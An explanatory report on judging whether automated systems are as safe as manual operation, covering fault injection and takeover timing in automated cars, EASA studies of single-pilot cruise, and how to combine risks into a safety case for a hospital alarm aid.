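Engineers should vary how quickly a false input develops as well as how large it is. Software can easily reject a position that jumps 30 metres in a second. A position that drifts by 10 centimetres a second will also be 30 metres out after five minutes, but without a jump for the software to detect.

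A second sensor helps only if it does not fail along with the first. Two cameras behind the same muddy windscreen may give the same wrong reading, so engineers need to corrupt both inputs at once. The number of runs grows quickly when faults are combined. With 20 inputs, four kinds of fault and 50 driving situations, testing one fault at a time takes 4,000 runs, but testing faults in every pair of inputs takes 152,000. A developer can do most of these in simulation and repeat a sample on the real vehicle, including all the runs with the worst results.

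The choice of faults also affects the estimate of how many go undetected. Suppose a false speed reading occurs once every 10,000 hours. If the system catches 99% of false readings in tests, engineers would estimate that one gets through about every million hours. But if they injected only large errors, and the system catches just 90% of realistic ones, one gets through about every 100,000 hours.

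Tests also need to include runs without faults. A system that hands over control whenever a reading looks slightly odd would score well on fault detection, but it would interrupt people so often that they might stop taking its warnings seriously.

### Timing the whole chain

When a fault occurs, the system has to detect it and warn someone, who then has to take over and deal with the situation. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, when a sensor fails 300 metres before a lane closure. The times below are invented.

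| Stage | Ordinary run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects the fault | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| It warns the driver | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| The driver looks up and takes the wheel | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| The driver understands the situation and brakes | 2.5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Total | 7 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Distance covered before braking | 210 metres | 375 metres |

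In the ordinary run, the driver has 90 metres left and can stop in 75 by braking hard at 6 m/s². In the slow run, the car is 75 metres into the closure when the driver brakes, and it crashes. A developer who reported only the average would hide that crash, and one who stopped timing when the driver's hands touched the wheel would leave out the last stage of both runs.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to stop itself. Braking gently at 3 m/s² takes 150 metres, so the car must start to brake within 5 seconds of the fault. Detection and warning take 1.5 of those seconds, which leaves the driver 3.5 seconds to respond. To give the driver 10 seconds, the car would need to be about 500 metres from the closure when the sensor failed. Tests should include drivers who respond at the last moment, when the car has already begun to stop and the driver may steer against it.

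In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the problem unaided. Adding up separate measurements of each stage can also be misleading, because a fault that the system is slow to detect may be hard for the driver to understand. Evaluators should time all the stages in the same runs.

### What counts as a pass

The right comparison depends on whether people face the same fault without the automation. Any car can have a burst tyre, so the evaluator can burst tyres at the same speed on a test track, first with attentive drivers and then with the automated system. The system passes if it leaves its lane no more often than the drivers do, within a margin fixed in advance.

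If the laser scanner on an automated car fails, the fair comparison is with a person driving an ordinary car on the same road with nothing wrong, because an ordinary car has no scanner to fail. Almost any fallback will look worse than that, so the frequency of the fault matters too. A car that crashes after 1 in 100 scanner failures may be tolerable if the scanner almost never fails, but not if it fails every week.

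The criterion should also cover where the vehicle stops. A driver whose engine is failing will usually try to reach the hard shoulder. An automated car that brakes smoothly to a halt in the fast lane puts its passengers and the people driving up behind them in more danger than if it had stopped on the shoulder.

### Failures and fallback in the UN rules

The UN's rules on automated driving treat a safe stop as the last resort for cars that hand control to a driver. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the Global Technical Regulation, the template that accompanies the draft UN Regulation No. 185. Some automated features need a "fallback user", a person who must resume control on request, while others must work without one. The system must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, it must bring the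 car to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal on what manufacturers must explain about their response to failures. The options are to use a fallback, redundant parts or different kinds of system that do the same job, or to remove some automated functions. In the same month, the final text of Regulation No. 185 incorporated changes to its fallback requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* explains that the guidance for both sets of rules also covers how the system and its users interact, and tests by assessors to confirm the manufacturer's results.

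A description of the fallback is useful only if someone tests it. An assessor could choose a fault the manufacturer did not expect, inject it while the driver is looking away, and check whether the car and driver behave as described.

A car can achieve a mitigated risk condition without doing so safely. SAE's *ADS* (April 2026), a proposal from an engineers' association, discusses the duty to report cars that fail to reach this condition when they need to. It points out that the duty does not cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place or has conflicts with other road users on the way. The regulation does not define an unsafe place. A car could therefore stop just beyond a blind bend without the manufacturer having a failed fallback to report. In its own tests, the manufacturer should record where the car stops and any near misses, as well as whether it stops.

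### Handing control to a driver

A driver can fail to act even while watching the road and holding the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed, without warning, to respond to a stationary car or a large bag ahead. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with it.

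The experiment is old, and its 28% is not a crash rate for current cars. It is still a good reason not to accept eye tracking or a hand on the wheel as proof that a driver is ready. To compare the results with manual driving, a developer would need to present the same obstacle to people driving without the automation.

Takeovers after a warning have received much more study. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined the results of 129 studies. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only on a screen, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when holding a device such as a phone.

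As with wrong advice, a driver's first takeover is therefore the best guide to what will happen in use, so a test should report it separately. If the maker allows drivers to use a phone, some test drivers should be holding one when the warning comes. A fast takeover can still be a bad one, so the evaluator should also record whether the driver brakes too hard or swerves into another lane.

### One pilot awake and one asleep

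An airliner in cruise cannot stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying. In Europe, large airliners must have at least two pilots. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. Airlines would then need fewer pilots on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations and requires it to be at least as safe overall as flying with two pilots.

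An autopilot flies the aircraft through most of the cruise in both the manual baseline and the proposed operation. The new equipment and procedures would have to replace the second pilot, who watches the first, checks decisions and can take over at once. EASA commissioned a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR to find out whether they could do so. The group reviewed earlier research, surveyed thousands of pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

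Pilots may already take short naps in flight under "controlled rest", which lets one pilot rest for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. In the version of the proposal that the researchers studied, a pilot could be off duty for 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up and get a briefing. Controlled rest already carries the risk of leaving one pilot alone, but the proposal would expose flights to that risk for much longer.

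### Nine crews and two emergencies

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a test in a full-motion Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Nine crews each flew two scenarios, for a total of 18 runs. In every run, the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone and could call the captain back by pressing a button. A researcher brought the captain back two or three minutes after the call, but the captain could not touch anything or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. This delay simulated sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, though the captains had actually been awake in a briefing room or coffee bar.

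In the medical scenario, a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires was passing Portugal when the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger. The passenger lost consciousness, improved, then became critically ill, and a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Meanwhile, strong winds closed Lisbon airport, the obvious place to land. Two pilots called the captain after the first message from the cabin and two after the second. The other five waited until the doctor asked them to land.

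In the technical scenario, one of the aircraft's two hydraulic systems overheated on a flight from Munich to San Francisco, and the pilot had to shut it down. This set off a chime and an amber warning, which the crews' instructions listed as a reason to call the captain. All nine pilots called within one to three minutes. When the captain sat down, the second hydraulic system began to fail too.

The difference between the scenarios suggests that lone pilots call for help more consistently when they have a clear rule. But with only nine successes out of nine, the rate at which pilots fail to call could still be as high as 28%, by the same calculation as for rare driving conditions. The pilots also knew that something would interrupt the captain's rest. On a real flight, they might hesitate to wake a senior colleague or disrupt the airline's schedule, and some said afterwards that they would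 probably have waited longer.

In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot diverted before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later changed the choice of airport. Six of the eight decisions to divert were made before the captain was back in his seat, and the crew later changed the airport in two of those cases. Some of the lone pilots' choices were clearly wrong, but others were only second best. One pilot set off for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and discovered the mistake while briefing the captain. In the hydraulic scenario, one crew changed to an airport with a longer runway and better weather.

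Waiting for the captain could cause problems too. After the double hydraulic failure, one pilot kept flying towards Iceland so that the captain could join in the decision, which took the aircraft further from the airports in Britain. Captains acted before the 15 minutes were up in five of the medical runs and six of the hydraulic ones. This test gives little reason to expect captains to obey a longer recovery period in an emergency, even if the airline's manual required one.

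Flying alone was easy for some pilots and close to the limit for others. On a scale from 0 to 10, two pilots rated their mental workload in the first part of the hydraulic scenario at 0 and two rated it at 10. The median was 7.9, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. Six of the captains helped earlier than the rules allowed, so these ratings may understate the workload of a pilot who is truly alone. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and later blamed the high workload. He noticed the mistake because of a second alarm and switched the autopilot back on.

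Several pilots attributed their success to the A350, whose autopilot kept working and whose screens listed each fault and the steps to take. They thought the same failures would have been much harder to manage in an older or less automated aircraft. The screens also made the faults easy to diagnose, and several crews suggested that a vaguer problem, such as an unreliable airspeed reading, would be a harder test. The study is therefore better evidence about faults that the aircraft displays than about silent ones.

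### No crews to compare them with

Niedermeier and Buch report no control runs in which both pilots stayed in the cockpit throughout, which is the study's most serious weakness as a test of equivalence. If, in half of cases, lone pilots choose an airport that the crew later rejects, we still need to know whether two pilots together would choose badly in, say, 5% of cases or 40%.

Some of the errors seem not to have been peculiar to lone pilots. In another run of the medical scenario, it was the returning captain who first chose Lisbon without noticing the closure. Being out of the cockpit when the notice arrived may have caused that mistake, but it could also have been an ordinary oversight. After the double hydraulic failure, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, although it still worked. They therefore calculated that they needed a runway so long that only London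 was suitable, about an hour further away, despite the aircraft's advice to land as soon as possible. The researchers couldn't tell whether the crews had left out reverse thrust deliberately. Two pilots who had never separated might have made the same calculation.

The numbers are also too small to give useful rates. Even if we treat the eight early diversions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share that crews would later change runs from 16% to 84%. Niedermeier and Buch set out to find problems, for which nine crews were enough, and they do not claim to have measured how often hazards would occur. The mistaken diversion to Lisbon, the early interventions by captains and the disconnected autopilot all show where equipment or procedures need to improve.

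### A test in which pilots slept

A smaller experiment did let pilots sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator early in the morning. This time the captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat. Two crews completed the full 150 minutes, and their engine caught fire about an hour after the first officer woke. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. The engine caught fire three minutes after the announcement.

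| Average time after the engine fire began | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew pushes the fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Crew releases the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Crew releases the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning clears | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The crews with a newly woken pilot took the urgent steps almost as quickly. One crew needed 11 minutes to clear the warning, which explains much of the difference in the last row, but Fischer and colleagues do not consider that step time-critical. However, one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs and check his own work. He managed this, but with more effort.

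The result is encouraging only in narrow circumstances. The fire began about four minutes after the pilots woke, so nobody had to respond straight from sleep. The two woken pilots with usable sleep recordings had both been in the lightest stage of sleep, and performance would probably be worse after waking from deep sleep or in the middle of the night. The researchers measured speed, but sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more. However, the pilots had slept for less than four hours the night before, so some may have been more tired than a normal crew.

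This experiment also lacked a normal two-pilot control group. Both columns of the table come from crews whose captain had spent a long time alone. The captains may have been the greater problem, since four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The ban on coffee and snacks may have made this worse. Without a control group flying the same route at the same hour, nobody can tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone and how much from getting up in the middle of the night.

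Neither experiment timed the whole process from failure to recovery. In the Munich experiment, the researchers fixed the captain's return time and nobody had to wake up. In the A320 experiment, an announcement woke the sleeping pilot before the emergency began. A complete test would start with a silent failure or an unwell pilot and keep timing until a fully alert crew had the aircraft under control.

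### Comparing one pilot with two, function by function

Because the experiments could not provide accident rates, Zon and Roelen compared the two ways of flying one task at a time. They went through more than 20 situations, including bad weather, smoke and a fuel leak. For each one, they asked what the second pilot contributes now and what could replace that contribution.

| What the flight needs | Two pilots on duty | One pilot awake and one asleep |
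|---|---|---|
| Someone to notice that the pilot flying is unwell | A colleague notices in about 90 seconds on average | No available device matches a colleague |
| A check on decisions and actions | The other pilot provides it | Software could check some predictable tasks, but nobody has found a full substitute |
| Help in an emergency | Immediate | Sleep inertia may impair the woken pilot for up to 35 minutes |
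| Oxygen after a sudden loss of cabin pressure | Both pilots are awake to put on masks | The sleeping pilot has to wake and put on a mask, perhaps within 15 seconds |
| Toilet breaks | One pilot covers for the other | The pilot flying can't leave the seat for up to two and a half hours |

The 90 seconds come from a 1971 experiment in which a pilot pretended to be subtly incapacitated, meaning conscious but not functioning properly. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) gives the range as 30 seconds to 4 minutes. The experiment is a weak basis for a precise standard because cockpits and crew training have changed a great deal since 1971. A new experiment with modern crews would provide a better baseline for any monitoring device.

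Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, according to one proposal. If a pilot becomes unwell at a random moment, the next visit will be seven and a half minutes away on average, five times as long as a colleague took in the 1971 experiment. A flight attendant might also miss subtle signs that a pilot would recognise, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Devices could monitor the pilot continuously. Some existing aircraft raise an alert if the crew haven't touched certain controls for a set time. But a healthy pilot may have nothing to do for long stretches of the cruise, so a short time limit would cause false alarms and a long one would delay detection. Sunglasses and changing light can interfere with eye-tracking cameras, and pilots may not accept sensors attached to their bodies. Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that can detect every form of incapacitation.

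False alarms matter because pilots so rarely become suddenly and completely incapacitated. Roelen and colleagues cite estimates for pilots aged 55 to 64 that range from once in 17 million hours to once in a million hours. Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm every 100 hours. In a million hours, it would wake the sleeping pilot 10,000 times unnecessarily and at most about once for a complete collapse. Drowsiness and partial incapacitation are more common, so some alarms for those would be useful, but nobody systematically records how often partial incapacitation occurs.

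These low rates are also a reason to compare function by function. An airline would need to fly millions of hours with lone pilots to see enough real collapses for a comparison, exposing passengers to the risk in the meantime. Testers can instead stage collapses in a simulator as often as they like.

However, the method can reject a proposal that is worse in one function and better in others. For example, a pilot who has slept for two hours might land more safely at the end of a long flight. Zon and Roelen could not determine whether the proposal would leave pilots better rested overall. In the A320 experiment, one of the two pilots who slept for the full period felt clearly less tired than the captain afterwards, and the other felt no different.

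### Not shown to be equivalent

In June 2025, Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main concerns were incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia. EASA accepts this conclusion for current cockpit designs, within the limits of the research.

The researchers had no accident rates to compare, so they did not show that single-pilot cruise is more dangerous. The strongest evidence of a disadvantage concerns incapacitation, which Zon and Roelen expect a lone pilot's monitoring system to detect later than a colleague would. But they based this on a comparison between an old experiment and the known weaknesses of current devices, and did not test a monitoring system and a colleague side by side.

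A regulator has enough reason to refuse permission if equivalence has not been shown. The party proposing the change has to provide the evidence, and airlines can keep flying with two pilots in the meantime.

The manufacturers argue that advanced aircraft systems, new procedures and training can make up for the missing pilot. They told the researchers that their aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition, but did not say how the monitors would work or how well they detect incapacitation. They also gave no details of the systems that would support briefings between the pilots. The study therefore could not test the strongest version of their proposal. The manufacturers may be right about future aircraft, but a regulator cannot give credit for equipment that no independent evaluator has been able to examine.

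Almost all the pilots in the Munich test worried about losing the second pilot's monitoring and cross-checks. Many still found the hydraulic failures manageable, and some suggested aids, such as software that recommends a diversion airport. Their concerns come from experience and deserve weight, but pilots have jobs at stake, and manufacturers also have a financial interest. Fischer and colleagues recruited only five crews in ten months, which they suspect was partly because the subject is politically sensitive, and the pilots who volunteered may not be typical.

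EASA has since turned its rulemaking towards new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. In the longer term, it envisages a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness. It would reconsider new ways of operating only if the technology proved its benefit in normal service. This order is sensible because evaluators can compare a monitor with a human colleague while the colleague is still there to help. However, tests with two pilots won't fully show how well the monitor works for a lone pilot, who may be drowsier after two hours than a pilot with company.

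A direct test would randomly assign crews to fly the same emergencies, some of them at night, with either both pilots on duty or one asleep. Suppose two-pilot crews choose a poor diversion airport in 20% of runs, and the regulator wants to rule out an increase of 10 percentage points. If crews do equally well either way, about 250 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of ruling out that increase, according to the formula used for the alarm aid's joint test. The Munich test had 18 runs in total, all of which started with one pilot alone.

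## Combining the results into one safety case

By the end of testing, a developer has separate results for ordinary cases, known weaknesses, bad advice and faults. The system may be safer than manual operation in some of these and less safe in others. To reach one judgement, the developer has to combine the results in a single calculation, then show that the figures can be trusted.

### Adding up the risk

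The total risk of an operation is

*R* = Σ *fᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *sᵢ*

where *fᵢ* is the share of cases (or miles) in condition *i*, *pᵢ* is the chance of a harmful mistake in that condition, and *sᵢ* is the average harm such a mistake does. The developer calculates this sum once for the new way of operating and once for the manual one.

In the earlier examples, the hospital alarm aid gave bad advice in 400 of 10,000 cases, including 60 of the 200 in which the patient took a heart-slowing drug. Nurses decided wrongly in 20% of cases without the aid, 10% with good advice and 60% with bad advice. Suppose a wrong decision kills 1 in 4 patients on the drug and 1 in 100 other patients.

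| Condition | Cases | Deaths without the aid | Deaths with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient, good advice | 9,460 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary patient, bad advice | 340 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Patient on the drug, good advice | 140 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Patient on the drug, bad advice | 60 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 29.6 | 24.0 |

The aid reduces deaths by 19% overall but increases them by 25% among patients on the drug, from 10 to 12.5. The sample claim for the aid allowed at most 10% more deaths in any group, so the aid does not meet it.

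The sample claim also required the aid to pass when judged only on cases where its advice was bad. No aid can do that if people sometimes follow its wrong advice, and here bad advice triples deaths. A floor makes more sense for groups that staff can recognise in advance. Nobody knows beforehand which ordinary patients will get bad advice, and the average risk for ordinary patients falls from 2.0 to 1.2 deaths per 1,000. The hospital should have limited the floor to recognisable groups before it saw the data, and set a separate cap on the harm from bad advice. It should also keep looking for what the 340 misjudged patients have in common, because they may include another group that is worse off.

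The conditions in the sum should not overlap, or some harm will count twice. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) deals with "safety of the intended functionality", the hazards that arise without a fault. It allows for overlap by treating the sum as an upper limit, since the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than their chances added together. An upper limit is cautious for the automated operation but not for the manual baseline, where it makes people look more dangerous than they are.

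Adding deaths to minor injuries also requires someone to decide how many minor injuries equal a death. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing automated driving, avoids this by suggesting a separate crash-rate limit for each severity class. It also limits the chance of dangerous behaviour while a given condition is present. If 1% of a car's miles are on roads with faded lane markings, and the car is allowed at most one dangerous swerve caused by those markings per million miles overall, then it is allowed at most one per 10,000 miles on those roads.

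### The break-even error rate

For an aid whose advice is either right or wrong, the sum reduces to a simple rule. Let *g* be the average gain when the advice is right, *l* the average loss when it is wrong, and *e* the share of advice that is wrong. The aid helps overall if

(1 − *e*) × *g* > *e* × *l*

which rearranges to

*e* < *g*/(*g* + *l*)

This limit is the break-even error rate. In the nursing experiment that Morey and colleagues describe in AI Frontiers, *g* was about 0.6 for the most correct predictions and *l* was about 1.1 for the most misleading, so the break-even rate is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.1), or about 35%. Their full ranges for the gain and loss give break-even rates from 31% to 41%. Ohio State University puts the gain from accurate predictions at 50% to 60%, which would lower the minimum to 29%.

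The rule treats every case as equally serious. If a given error of judgement does *k* times as much harm in the cases the aid gets wrong, the limit becomes *g*/(*g* + *kl*).

| Harm in the cases the aid gets wrong, compared with the others | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| The same | 35% |
| 5 times as much | 10% |
| 10 times as much | 5% |
| 50 times as much | 1% |

A model that is wrong in 8% of cases looks safe according to the first row, but it does more harm than good if its errors occur in patients for whom a mistake is ten times as dangerous.

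The developer can get the same result by weighting each case by the harm a wrong decision would do. The alarm aid's error rate is then 12% instead of 4%, because patients on the drug count 25 times as much as the others. Its break-even rate is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, so it still helps overall. Its error rate among patients on the drug is 30%, so it does them net harm.

### Why the extremes are a poor guide to the average

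The 35% is only an illustration, because the gain and loss figures come from the best and worst predictions, and many predictions on a real ward fall between them.

Suppose 60% of a ward's predictions are as good as the best in the experiment, 10% are as bad as the worst, and 30% are middling. An analyst who counts the middling ones as good would calculate an average gain of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.43. But if middling predictions make judgement worse by 0.3, the average gain is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.16, just over a third as much.

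The hospital therefore needs to know how predictions at each level of quality affect nurses' decisions, and what share of its own predictions falls at each level. A joint test can measure the effects, but the hospital has to calculate the shares from the ward's own records.

### A simulation of nursing thresholds

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, calculated how accurate an aid must be to keep nurses' errors below a chosen target. The main model is

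error rate = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

In the model, reliance is the chance that the nurse follows the aid. By assumption, it rises with the aid's accuracy and the task's difficulty, and falls with the nurse's experience. For a new nurse on a complex task with an aid that is 70% accurate, reliance is about 0.88, so the predicted error rate is 0.88 × 0.3, or 26%. The table gives the accuracy needed for two targets.

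| Nurse and task | Errors below 10% | Errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| New nurse, complex task | 89% | 78% |
| New nurse, simple task | 85% | 67% |
| Nurse with ten years' experience, complex task | 88% | 74% |
| Nurse with ten years' experience, simple task | 81% | 54% |

No nurses took part in the experiments behind these figures. Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from three experiments in which 3,502 people recruited online predicted whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and difficulty, based on theory and earlier research. Tajima considers the ranking of nurses and tasks more useful than the exact percentages, but the ranking follows largely from those assumptions.

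The model also assumes that nurses follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. If they followed wrong advice only half as often, the accuracy needed to keep a new nurse's errors on complex tasks below 20% would fall from 78% to 52%. A joint test with real nurses would show which figure is closer to the truth.

A target of 10% or 20% doesn't show whether the aid is better than no aid. Tajima's fuller model allows that comparison because it includes the nurse's own accuracy. With reliance *R*, the aid's accuracy *A* and the nurse's accuracy *p*, the error rate is *R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*). Subtracting the unaided error rate, 1 − *p*, leaves *R*(*p* − *A*), so in this model an aid reduces errors only if it is more accurate than the nurse. This result assumes that nurses can't tell good advice from bad. If they can, a less accurate aid may still help.

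Tajima also compares the thresholds with the accuracy of language models on complex clinical tasks, given as 50% to 70%. That range comes from studies published in 2024, so it doesn't describe current models. The formula still works with newer figures, but Tajima warns against using it to authorise a system without testing nurses' behaviour.

### When nobody knows how often a condition occurs

The frequencies are often the weakest part of the sum. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) points out that the chance of meeting a given weather or road condition varies between countries and that the data may not be public.

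One solution is to report the break-even frequency. In the example, the alarm aid prevents about 0.83 deaths per 1,000 ordinary patients and causes 12.5 per 1,000 patients on the drug. It reduces total deaths only if fewer than 0.83/(0.83 + 12.5), or about 6%, of patients take the drug. The manager of a general ward may be confident that the share is below 6%, while a heart specialist may know that it is much higher on their ward.

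The developer can also give a range. If between 1% and 10% of patients take the drug, the effect of the aid lies between 28% fewer deaths and 7% more. The sample claim allowed up to 5% more deaths overall, so the developer can't make the claim until someone narrows the range.

Setting a minimum level of performance for every condition avoids the problem. If the aid is no worse than unaided care in any condition, it can't be worse overall, whatever the mix of conditions. If it is at most 10% worse in each condition, it is at most 10% worse overall. This reasoning fails only if the aid changes how often the conditions occur, for example because nurses who trust it check patients less often and more patients deteriorate.

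Nobody can measure how often unforeseen conditions occur, but they still carry risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that road-vehicle developers must show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is also acceptable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates at the consultancy Adelard for Britain's defence laboratory. They suggest assuming the worst case or starting with a limited deployment when the likelihood of failure is hard to estimate.

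In a worst-case estimate for the alarm aid, we might assume that 0.5% of cases fall outside every listed condition, that the advice is wrong in all of them, and that 1 in 4 wrong decisions is fatal. In 10,000 cases, the aid would then cause 50 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 extra deaths, almost as many as the 5.6 it prevents. These assumptions are pessimistic, but they show how much the safety case depends on having found the dangerous conditions.

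### The argument as a tree

A safety case must also show that the figures in the calculation are right. In the Adelard templates, a main claim rests on smaller claims, and the smallest rest directly on evidence. A "side claim" justifies each step. For example, if a developer divides patients into two groups, the side claim is that every patient belongs to one of them.

Hawkins and colleagues first divide the main claim into safety within the conditions the system was designed for and safety outside them. The next table shows this division for a revised alarm aid that withholds its advice when a patient is taking a heart-slowing drug. The main claim is that adult patients on one hospital's general wards are at least as safe when nurses use the aid as when they don't.

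| Claim | Evidence | Objection a reviewer should raise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Patients are as safe when the aid gives advice | Claims 1.1 to 1.4 | Do these claims also hold on nights with temporary staff? |
| 1.1 The list of weak conditions is complete enough | Hazard analysis, error rates by patient group, a year of incident reports | Some records lack medication data, so the analysis may have missed other drugs |
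| 1.2 Deaths rise by at most 5% overall | The risk sum, and a ward trial that counted emergency transfers to intensive care | Fewer transfers could mean that nurses are missing patients who need one |
| 1.3 Deaths rise by at most 10% in any recognisable group | A joint test with good and bad advice for each group | The nurses had one patient at a time and no interruptions |
| 1.4 Nurses notice when a sensor fails | Fault injection on a mock ward | Engineers tested lost readings but not plausible false ones |
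| 2. Patients are as safe when the aid withholds advice | Claims 2.1 and 2.2 | Can staff tell withheld advice from a low-risk score? |
| 2.1 The aid recognises every patient on the drug | A comparison with pharmacy records | A new patient's medication may take hours to reach the record |
| 2.2 Nurses assess these patients as well as before | A joint test with the "no advice" screen | The nurses had recent experience of working without the aid |

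A complete case would also need a claim that the aid will remain safe as patients, staff and software change.

Bloomfield and colleagues call such objections defeaters and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. The 25% rise in deaths among patients on the drug was a rebutting defeater for the original aid. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The objection about transfers is of this kind, because transfers could fall either because nurses treat patients earlier or because they overlook them. The hospital could find out which by having doctors review the records of patients who died on the ward, without telling the doctors which patients had nurses who used the aid.

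The objection about medication records concerns the limits of the aid's approved use. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to test what happens as a system approaches and crosses such a limit in either direction. A patient who has just stopped taking the drug may still have it in their blood, so the aid could start giving advice again too soon. The hospital could require a pharmacist to confirm the medication list before the aid gives any advice, and extend the restriction for a few days after the last dose. These measures answer the objection by narrowing the claim, so the developer has to rewrite it and tell the staff.

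### How safety cases go wrong

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives three main ways AI assurance can fail. The assurance may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public and others who need to understand them.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A safety case can therefore prove that a system meets all its requirements and still leave out a hazard.

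Drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly makes this more likely. A safety case for the alarm aid that covers only the algorithm would leave out how nurses respond, how many patients each nurse has and how software updates reach the wards, all of which can make the algorithm's advice more dangerous.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance. They recommend asking whether evidence also supports the opposite claim. For example, a lack of complaints from nurses is weak evidence that the aid gives good advice, because nurses who don't realise it has misled them won't complain. They also recommend a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. A finished case should refute each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

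*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI systems are judged against people or older systems that nobody formally certified. An aid might therefore be no worse than manual operation on a ward and still be unsafe, because the ward was already dangerously understaffed. The reviewer should ask whether the manual baseline was acceptable, as well as whether the aid matches it.

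A case should also distinguish how safe the system is from how confident anyone can be that it is that safe. The alarm aid's main claim depends on all six lower claims in the table. If the hospital is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%, so it would be wrong to state "95% confidence" for the whole case.

Hawkins and colleagues observe that the people who accept a risk are often not the ones who bear it. With the original version of the alarm aid, the developer and the hospital would have accepted extra deaths among patients on the drug in return for fewer deaths among others. A safety case should identify the groups that carry more risk and who agreed to it on their behalf.

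### Decisions other than yes or no

A developer can narrow the operational design domain to exclude a condition in which the system performs poorly, if the system or its operator can recognise that condition in time. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that must not drive itself in very heavy rain. It hands back control when its automatic wipers reach their fastest setting, which happens before the rain reaches the limit. If the rain keeps crossing the limit, control could pass back and forth repeatedly. A minimum wait before the car resumes driving itself would prevent this. After excluding a condition, the developer should recalculate the overall benefit, because the system now handles fewer cases.

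**Withholding advice.** If the alarm aid gives no advice about patients on the drug, and nurses assess those patients as well as they did before they had the aid, total deaths fall from 24.0 to 21.5. But nurses may not assess them as well. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test in which an AI withheld some predictions from clinicians. This undid part of the harm from inaccurate predictions, but the clinicians missed more cases that needed treatment than they did without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance. Clinicians with experience of AI did not show this effect, so training might help.

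Withholding the alarm aid's advice would do more harm than giving it if nurses' accuracy without advice fell from 80% to below 75%. That accuracy would have to stay at 78% or more to keep within the 10% margin.

The hospital should also use a fixed rule, such as a list of drugs, instead of relying on the model to detect when it is likely to be wrong. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical language models, a model declined to answer in only 13% of the cases where human reviewers thought it should. When it did decline, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time.

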